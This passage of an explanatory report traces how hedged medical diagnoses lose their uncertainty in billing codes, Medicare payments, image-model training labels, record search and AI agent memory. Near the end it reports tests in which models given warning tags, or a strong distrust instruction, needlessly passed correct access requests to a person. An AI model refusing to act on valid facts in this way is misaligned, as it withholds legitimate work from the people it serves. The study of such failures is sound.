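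These figures also show that the Rogan-Gladen correction is sensitive to small changes in specificity when a condition is rare. The study rounds the specificity to 99.9%, but the counts, among almost 480,000 visits, give 99.946%. The formula returns 1,313 patients with the exact figure and 1,069 with the rounded one.

Other studies found the same cause but did not measure a collapse rate. *Validation of methods to identify people with idiopathic inflammatory myopathies* covers a group of muscle diseases in English hospital data. Of 142 patients with a false code, 25 were under investigation for the disease when they were coded as having it. *Development and evaluation of an EHR‐based computable phenotype* covers children with Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. "Rule out Crohn's" visits were one of the two main sources of false cases in that study.

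### Requiring two claims

To avoid counting diagnoses that were only suspected, researchers who use American insurance claims count a condition only if it appears on at least two claims from doctors or outpatient clinics, more than 30 days apart. SEER-Medicare's *Calculation of Comorbidity Weights*, instructions for a large cancer database, explains that a doctor may have recorded a diagnosis as present when the correct entry was "rule out". If a scan excludes the disease, the same code is unlikely to appear again a month later. The National Cancer Institute's *CoRe Comorbidity Files* still use a version of the rule in 2026.

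Losing hedges can make a large difference to counts. Klabunde, Harlan and Warren (2006), in *Data sources for measuring comorbidity*, compared hospital records and claims for 1,382 cancer patients. Without a filter for "rule out" diagnoses, other illnesses appeared more than 1.7 times as common in the claims from before the cancer diagnosis. Some of the excess was real, since the filter also removes real illnesses that a doctor recorded only once.

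The table shows the share of patients with the code who really had the condition, in three studies that checked codes against medical records.

| Condition | One code or more | Two or more | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, women in one US health system | 80.5% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 23 chronic conditions, average | 90% | 94% | – |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | – | 55.7% | 65.5% |

The HIV figures come from *Validation of human immunodeficiency virus diagnosis codes among women enrollees* (Pocobelli, Oliver and colleagues, 2024). US coders may record HIV only when a clinician has confirmed it, yet for 53 of 272 women the records did not confirm the infection by the date of the first code. Requiring a second code removed most of the false cases and few of the true ones, because people with HIV see doctors often.

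For other conditions, requiring a second code loses many more real cases. Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026), in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, found that this rule removed 38% of patients on average. It removed 65% of those with colon polyps, although every polyp chart they reviewed, under either rule, showed a real case. In *Identifying patients with diabetes and the earliest date of diagnosis*, 27% of patients with diabetes had no second code during the study. The rule suits pneumonia especially poorly, because a doctor may treat it once and never record it again.

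Repeated claims don't always confirm a diagnosis either. The 55.7% in the table comes from *Validation of rheumatoid arthritis diagnoses in health care utilization data*. Requiring a prescription for an arthritis drug as well as two claims raised the figure to 86.2%, which suggests that evidence of treatment can confirm a diagnosis better than a third claim. *Validation of a case definition for depression in administrative data* tested a rule of two claims in a year or one hospital record. Three in ten of the cases it identified were false, and it missed 39% of the real ones.

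The two-claims rule is a way to guess whether a diagnosis was hedged after the hedge has been lost. AI systems could make that guess less reliable. If a doctor copies "possible pneumonia" from an old note into a new one five weeks later, and the software records both as "pneumonia", one uncertain remark becomes two claims on different dates and satisfies the rule.

### Payment by diagnosis

In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover older and disabled people, and pays more for those with more serious diagnoses. HHS-OIG's *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026), an audit by the health department's inspector general, explains that CMS multiplies a base rate by each person's risk score. The score includes a factor for each group of diseases that counts towards payment, and diagnoses from one calendar year set the payments for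 the whole of the next.

HHS-OIG looked at people whose doctors had reported an acute stroke in 2020 although no hospital had reported one for them. This is suspicious because an acute stroke is an emergency that needs hospital treatment. The codes were worth about $1,990 per person in 2021. In a sample of 97 people, the medical records supported none of the codes, and HHS-OIG estimated potential net overpayments of $462 million for 2021. Earlier audits of individual insurers had found 1,146 of 1,185 acute stroke diagnoses unsupported.

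Most of these errors were about timing, not lost hedges. In 68 of the 97 cases, the code presented a past stroke as current. The auditors also chose codes they already suspected, so the failure rate is a poor guide to diagnosis codes in general. Still, the audit establishes that losing part of a statement's status, in this case "in the past", can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Dropping "possible" from a diagnosis made at a clinic visit would likewise create an unsupported diagnosis. It would not do so in the final diagnosis of a hospital stay, because American coders must record "possible stroke" there as a stroke anyway.

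CMS doesn't check diagnoses before it pays. *Program Integrity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, estimates that improper payments in Medicare Advantage were $23.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, or 6.1% of spending. The causes include diagnoses that no longer apply and diagnoses that came from the patient rather than a valid provider. The second is a case of lost attribution. But the total also covers missing paperwork and underpayments, and the report has no separate figure for hedged diagnoses.

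CMS acknowledges that insurers have an incentive to report too many diagnoses. It mainly responds by auditing those diagnoses afterwards, but the audits are years behind. By its own schedule, CMS would not have started all the audits for payment year 2022 until January 2027, more than five years after doctors made some of the diagnoses. The health department says it is using AI and more human coders to catch up, though GAO has not received details of the technology. Any AI used in these audits needs to be tested separately on hedged notes, because one that reads "possible stroke" as "stroke" would approve codes it should reject.

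### What is known about AI coding tools

GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a short briefing, not an audit, found few independent studies of how accurate these tools are. One developer reports more than 95% accuracy at a group of five hospitals, but a tool could score that high overall and still drop every hedge. Some AI scribes don't keep the recording or transcript, so nobody can check later whether the doctor said "possible". GAO warns that mistakes could lead to overpayment or underpayment, and calls the effect on total health spending uncertain.

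OPEN MINDS's *BCBS Analysis Finds AI-Driven Coding Linked To $663 Million* reports a study of Blue Cross Blue Shield claims that linked $663 million in inpatient spending to hospitals' AI coding tools. Insurers have an interest in this conclusion, and an association can't show whether the tools added diagnoses of illnesses patients didn't have or recorded real ones that people used to miss. Regulators are concerned about the first possibility. HCC Buddy's *OIG's first MA compliance guidance since 1999 names AI EHR prompts* (2026), an article on a trade site for coders, reports that the inspector general's guidance of February 2026 treats the use of AI-generated prompts to add unsupported diagnoses as fraud and abuse.

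No published study seems to have followed a hedge from a doctor's note through an AI system to a paid claim. Neither Du and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues looked at claims. The stroke audit covered codes from 2020, before hospitals had today's language models. It is reasonable to infer that AI systems that drop hedges will produce some wrong payments, but the evidence is not enough to estimate their number or cost.

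A hospital could measure how often software drops these hedges by repeating the Calgary study on visits that software has coded. Staff would search the written diagnoses for "query", "possible" or "rule out", then count how many of the matches have the code for the disease itself.

### Tentative diagnoses that stay in the file

Most electronic medical records include a problem list, which shows a patient's conditions whenever a doctor opens the file. A tentative diagnosis can enter the record and stay there because nobody is responsible for removing it. Burles and colleagues describe how this can happen in an emergency department. A doctor writes "?PE" (possible pulmonary embolism) as the discharge diagnosis and goes off shift before the scan result arrives, and the colleague who takes over may never change it.

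Record software can lead doctors to enter a diagnosis they don't mean to make. Many systems, including the widely used Epic, require a diagnosis with every test order, and no specific code exists for a condition that is still being evaluated. Kang and colleagues found that doctors had often entered osteoporosis or an aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) when they ordered the test for it. One in four of the osteoporosis charts they reviewed didn't support the diagnosis, and requiring a second code made no difference.

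Wrong entries also turn up in family doctors' files. *Do GPs know their patients with cancer?* compared Dutch practice records with the national cancer registry and found 1,644 possibly false cancer diagnoses. That number includes real cancers that a practice had entered more than once, so it isn't a count of healthy people labelled as cancer patients.

A doctor who sees "pulmonary embolism" in the history of the woman from the clinic might order scans she doesn't need, or treat her as a high-risk patient before an operation. This danger to patients has been poorly measured. The Calgary and Los Angeles researchers checked whether codes were right but didn't track what happened to patients with wrong ones.

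A status field helps only if somebody updates it. When a test result arrives, the software can find entries for the same condition that are marked "Possible" or "To be checked" and prompt the doctor to confirm the condition or rule it out. It can also use the source stored with each entry to count ten copies of one "?PE" as a single suspicion.

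## When other AI systems learn from the record or act on it

Software reads many records before any person does. Developers train image models on labels extracted from reports, search tools fetch entries to answer a doctor's question, and AI agents make decisions from facts that another model stored. A researcher who finds "Possible" in a status column can stop and ask what to do about it, but a program ignores the status unless its developers set it up to use that column.

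### Training image models on hedged reports

To learn what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, an image model needs thousands of labelled images, usually with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Labelling them by hand is slow, so developers extract the labels from radiologists' reports. They then have to choose a number for "possible pneumonia".

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) compared five ways to train a model on uncertain labels, using 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford. A set of rules labelled 14 findings in each report as positive, negative or uncertain. The training set had 4,576 studies labelled positive for pneumonia and 15,658 labelled uncertain, so counting every uncertain study as positive would more than quadruple the number of pneumonia cases. The positive, uncertain and negative counts add up to the whole training set, so reports that didn't mention pneumonia were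 apparently counted as negative.

The five options were:

1. Ignore the uncertain label. The image still trains the model on its other findings.
2. Count "uncertain" as absent.
3. Count "uncertain" as present.
4. Replace "uncertain" with a probability, known as a soft label.
5. Keep "uncertain" as a class of its own. The model then outputs three probabilities, and the researchers drop the one for "uncertain" and rescale the others. With 0.2 for absent, 0.3 for present and 0.5 for uncertain, the final answer is 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.6.

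They tested the models on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images themselves. The table shows AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Treatment of "uncertain" | Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Oedema | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
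| Ignored | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Absent | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Present | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Soft label | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Own class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

No option was best for every finding. Counting hedged findings as present was best for atelectasis and worst for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. With only 200 studies, most of the differences could be due to chance. The gap between the best and worst options was statistically significant only for atelectasis and the enlarged heart.

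Irvin and colleagues attribute the pattern to what radiologists tend to mean by their wording. Radiologists often wrote "possible atelectasis" when they thought atelectasis was the most likely reading of the image. Reports also often said "atelectasis versus consolidation", which the rules marked as uncertain for both. The radiologists who reviewed those images often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. Many "uncertain" heart labels came from borderline enlargement or from phrases such as "stable cardiac contours", which could describe a large heart or a normal one. The one label "uncertain" therefore covered a likely finding, one of two rival findings, a borderline measurement and a comparison with an earlier scan.

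These results don't justify recording "possible atelectasis" as present in a patient's file. A training label is a guess about the image, and the labelling choice that produced the best image model doesn't show what the radiologist asserted. A data set should keep "uncertain" as its own value so that each developer can decide how to treat it. That decision is still unsettled. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) compares counting uncertain oedema as present with counting it as absent, and *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) adopts CheXpert's scheme with "uncertain" as a separate state.

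### How soft labels work

A soft label fits into the usual loss formula. If q is the target, which can be 0, 1 or anything in between, and p is the model's output, the loss for one image is

loss = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

The table shows the loss for three outputs.

| Model's output | Target 0 | Target 0.3 | Target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 3.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 1.20 |
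| 0.90 | 2.30 | 1.64 | 0.11 |

When "possible pneumonia" has a target of 0.3, the loss is lowest if the model outputs exactly 0.3 and rises as the output moves towards 0 or 1. A target of 1 instead pushes the output towards 1 for every "possible pneumonia", as if the diagnosis were certain.

At the hospital where follow-up confirmed 120 of 400 "possible" findings, giving all 400 images a target of 0.3 has the same average effect as knowing that 30% of them are real, which is much better than labeling all 400 as present. But the 120 real cases and the 280 others get the same target, so the model can't learn the difference between them from these labels. It has to learn that from the images with definite labels.

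The soft labels in *CheXpert* came from the images, not the reports. The researchers first trained a model that ignored the uncertain labels, then used its predicted probability for each uncertain image as the target for a second model. Whether a report said "likely" or "cannot exclude" did not affect the target, and any mistakes of the first model passed into the second. The probabilities that Rabaey and colleagues assign to hedged findings could serve as targets that reflect the wording, though only two radiologists set the endpoints of their scale.

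### The arm and shoulder study

*Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* repeats part of this comparison, using a language model to extract the labels. GPT-4o read German reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb, and filled in a template of 25 to 29 findings with "true", "false" or "uncertain". The prompt listed hedging words in both languages. GPT-4o got 98.6% of the labels right but missed many of the reports that contained an uncertain finding.

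| | Uncertain reports found, Aachen | Uncertain reports found, Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| Collarbone | 2 of 9 | 10 of 16 |
| Elbow | 48 of 78 | 26 of 49 |
| Thumb | 21 of 38 | 40 of 48 |

Across both hospitals, it missed 91 of 238 (38%). The published figures don't show how many of those became "true" and how many became "false".

The researchers then trained two image models for each body part, one with "uncertain" changed to "true" and one with it changed to "false". They settled every uncertain case in the test images by checking follow-up scans. The average AUCs on the Aachen images were almost the same: 0.80 and 0.81 for the collarbone, 0.80 and 0.80 for the elbow, and 0.76 and 0.78 for the thumb, with no significant difference for any finding.

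This comparison doesn't rule out that hedges matter for training. The data used to train and tune the models had only 765 "uncertain" labels, about 0.5% of the total, so the two versions were nearly identical. In *CheXpert*, by contrast, 12.8% of studies were uncertain for consolidation alone. The hedges that GPT-4o missed also had the same label in both versions, so the comparison didn't test their effect. The researchers say the lack of a difference may reflect low statistical power.

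### Searching a patient's records

A doctor might ask an AI system whether a patient has ever had pneumonia. The system searches the records and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes an answer. If the search returns "pneumonia" without its status, the model may report a suspicion as a diagnosis.

*ClinicalBench* reports that a system that treats every condition as present can be right at most 84.3% of the time, because the other 15.7% have a different status. This cap depends partly on what is counted. The 15.7% is the share of entries in the patient graph built for the test. Among individual mentions in the notes, the share is 11.5%, which raises the cap to 88.5%. The cap also depends on the cue-based classifier that assigned the statuses, which was right only half the time when it chose "possible". If half of the 94 "possible" entries were really present, the cap for the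 graph would be 85.5%.

The cap also assumes that "present" is the best guess for every condition. Suppose a record has 100 mentions of diabetes, 95 of them present, and 100 mentions of a collapsed lung, 30 of them present and 70 absent. Always guessing "present" is right 62.5% of the time. A system that has learned to guess "present" for diabetes and "absent" for a collapsed lung is right 82.5% of the time without reading any status.

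The cap applies only if the system can't see the original words. A search tool that returns the sentence "no evidence of pneumonia" gives the language model the status even if no field records it. But the cap is far too high for some users. A doctor who asks only about conditions that were suspected or excluded will get a wrong answer every time from a system that always reports "present".

### Adding the status to the search

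*ClinicalBench* tested how making the status available affected a model's answers. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 400 questions about 43 patients from one Boston hospital and was given different material in each condition. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automatic grader marked correct.

| What the model received | All questions | Denied conditions | Uncertain conditions | Order of events | Past conditions |
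|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 21.8 | 44.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Graph entries and documents, no status | 50.0 | 66.4 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 42.0 |
| The same with status | 46.2 | 89.1 | 52.5 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Status, with a search suited to the question | 60.2 | 75.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| All the patient's notes | 59.2 | 85.5 | 35.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |

Adding the status improved answers about denied and uncertain conditions but made answers about time much worse. The overall drop from 50.0% to 46.2% could be due to chance. When asked about the order of events, the model tended to list the status labels. It also treated "history of depression" as meaning the depression was over.

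The system did better once it matched its search to the type of question. For a question about current problems, it kept only entries marked as current, and for one about changes, it compared the entries from two hospital stays. It used keywords to identify the type, but this often failed. It scored 68.5% when it was given the correct type each time.

The model scored 59.2% when given all the notes, about the same as the version that a hospital could run in practice. So when a patient's notes fit into the model's input, the original text may be a reasonable alternative to an elaborate index.

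The scores for uncertain conditions deserve little trust. The grader accepted any answer that contained a word such as "possible" or "may", without comparing it with the reference answer, and a model that has just read "possible" in the search results will tend to repeat it. The physician who built the system also wrote the test and audited the reference answers, finding faults in 56% of them. In a comparison that relied only on two outside physicians, both accepted 12 of 50 answers written without records and 23 of 50 from the full system. That is good evidence that access to the records helps, but it doesn't show how much the status contributed.

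Ordinary search by meaning won't separate hedged entries from definite ones either. Such a search turns each sentence into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) measured how similar several sentences were to "Alice's clearance is admin", on a scale where 1 is identical. A confident paraphrase scored 0.90 and a version with "probably" scored 0.91. A simple classifier could recover the hedge perfectly from the lists of numbers, but the similarity score didn't reflect it. A search for established cases therefore also needs to filter on the status field.

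### Agents that act on stored facts

Many AI agents keep notes from one conversation to the next. Products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to turn each conversation into short "facts", which the agent reads later. The agent may then act on a fact without anyone looking at the conversation it came from.

Kwon tested this with an invented employee, Alice, and an agent that grants or refuses access to files. Early in a conversation, somebody mentions that Alice has been promoted to administrator, and the conversation moves on. The promotion was real, but Alice later became a viewer again, in a conversation that the memory product never received. Kwon ran four such conversations through each product and had the agent decide four requests after each one.

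| | mem0 | LangMem |
|---|---|---|
| Correction in the same conversation | 0 of 16 wrongly granted | 0 of 16 wrongly granted |
| No correction in the conversation | 11 of 16 wrongly granted | 12 of 16 wrongly granted |

Both products recorded the correction when it was there. Without it, mem0 stored that Alice was promoted "around June 19, 2026" and is now handling software releases. LangMem stored that she was promoted "last week", and the record will still say that a year later. Nothing prompted the agent to ask whether the promotion still held.

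Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but the ones in the published list are merely casual, such as "Alice made admin last Friday". The stale case is mostly about losing track of when something was true, like the stroke codes that recorded an old stroke as current. A smaller test with a third product, Zep, used real hedges about twelve people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact, but it did turn "rumor has it" into one for 11 of the 12. It also dropped the speaker from an attributed claim for all 12, though it kept the original message too.

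### Which hedges an agent heeds

To test the effect of wording, Kwon bypassed the memory products and gave five models the same false claim directly, that Alice is an administrator. The table shows how often each model granted access that Alice shouldn't have. The 81% in the first row depends on the mix of requests, so the differences between rows matter more than that figure.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
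|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably", "may be", "might be" | 0% | 0% | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| "Unverified", "not confirmed", "never checked" | 0% | 1% | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |

The models mostly held back when the claim was hedged, but they treated "reportedly" much like a plain statement. In a related test, "allegedly" rarely stopped Llama and stopped the other two models more often. This is worrying for police and workplace records, where attribution is often the only sign that nobody has established the claim. More capable models may do better. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tested, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three kinds of hearsay wording.

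Attaching an "unverified" tag to every stored fact did not reliably solve the problem, and it made some models refuse to act on correct facts.

| Model | Wrong grants, no tag | Wrong grants, with tag | Correct facts needlessly passed to a person, with tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
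| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

A stronger instruction not to trust the stored fact stopped the models from wrongly granting requests, but only because every model then passed every request to a person, even when the fact was right.

Kwon's explanation is that a model can disregard a label beside a confident sentence more easily than doubt built into the sentence itself. That seems plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The wording "recorded but never verified" reads much like a label, yet it cut wrong grants to 1% or less on all five models in the test of wordings. Small differences in phrasing evidently matter, so a developer has to test the exact words the agent will see.

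Adding a second source did work. Kwon gave three of the models both the wrong memory and a staff directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer. All three decided every request correctly and passed none to a person. They also granted legitimate requests when the directory and the memory agreed. The directory was correct by design, so the test didn't cover cases where both sources are out of date.

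Prompting the model that writes the facts to keep any hedge or attribution also helped. Its notes from hearsay then led to wrong grants in 10% of cases instead of 45%, and it added no hedges to confident statements. But later rewriting can still remove the hedge, even from the labelled lines that survive compression best.

All of these scenarios are small and artificial. Alice is fictional, each memory condition has only 16 requests, and few companies would let an agent grant access based on a remembered chat. The models ran without random variation, so the percentages describe these particular cases exactly but can't be read as rates for real agents. They are most useful for comparing one wording with another.

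### Keeping several possibilities in memory

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different design, which stores several candidate conclusions with a score for each. If an online service keeps timing out, an ordinary memory might store "the service has failed", and the agent would never try it again. The new design also stores "the service is limiting requests", so the agent has a reason to retry.

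Each new piece of supporting evidence raises a candidate's score. If the current score is p and the strength of the new evidence is d, then

new score = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), up to a maximum of 0.99

With p = 0.7 and d = 0.6, the new score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.88. Evidence for a rival candidate cuts the score to 0.25.

Liao and colleagues tested the design on household tasks in a text-based simulation and on questions about long conversations. They also ran versions with parts removed.

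| Version | Household tasks completed | Score on conversation questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| All candidates stored, but the agent doesn't see their scores | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Only the likeliest candidate stored | 28.7% | 22.6 |

The middle row comes closest to directly testing what happens when uncertainty is stored but not read. The scores were still in the memory, but hiding them from the agent lowered its performance by 8 points on the household tasks and by about a third on the questions. Keeping the alternatives visible helped even without the scores, at least on the household tasks.

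The design is untested on hedged text and isn't ready for it. Every new candidate starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9, however weak the evidence. If the model reads "possible pneumonia" and rates the evidence at 0.3, the system stores 0.7. The formula also treats each observation as independent, so copied notes raise the score even though they add no information about the patient. If doctors copy the same phrase into four later notes, and each copy counts as new evidence of strength 0.3, the score climbs to 0.93.

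It wouldn't reliably help with Alice either. An old entry becomes less likely to turn up in a search, but its score doesn't fall with age, so if the agent did retrieve the promotion, it would look as certain as it did the day somebody mentioned it. Liao and colleagues also say that their scores are not calibrated probabilities.

### Testing whether the status is read

A developer can test whether a system uses the status by changing only the status. For a search tool or an agent, this means preparing pairs of otherwise identical records, such as one marked "Present" and one marked "Possible" for the same pneumonia, and asking the same question about each. The answer should change when the difference matters. The test should also check that the definite record still leads to a definite answer, because otherwise a system that refers every case to a person would pass.

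Retraining an image model for every pair would take too many resources. Its developers can instead count how many training labels change when "uncertain" is treated as absent instead of present. If the share is as small as the 0.5% in the arm and shoulder study, they will learn little from comparing the two models, and their time is better spent checking the extraction for missed hedges.

If an agent makes the same decisions whatever an entry's status, rewording the status tag may not be enough. Developers can write ordinary code that stops the agent from acting on an entry unless its status is "Present", its date is recent enough and, for decisions with serious consequences, a second source supports it.
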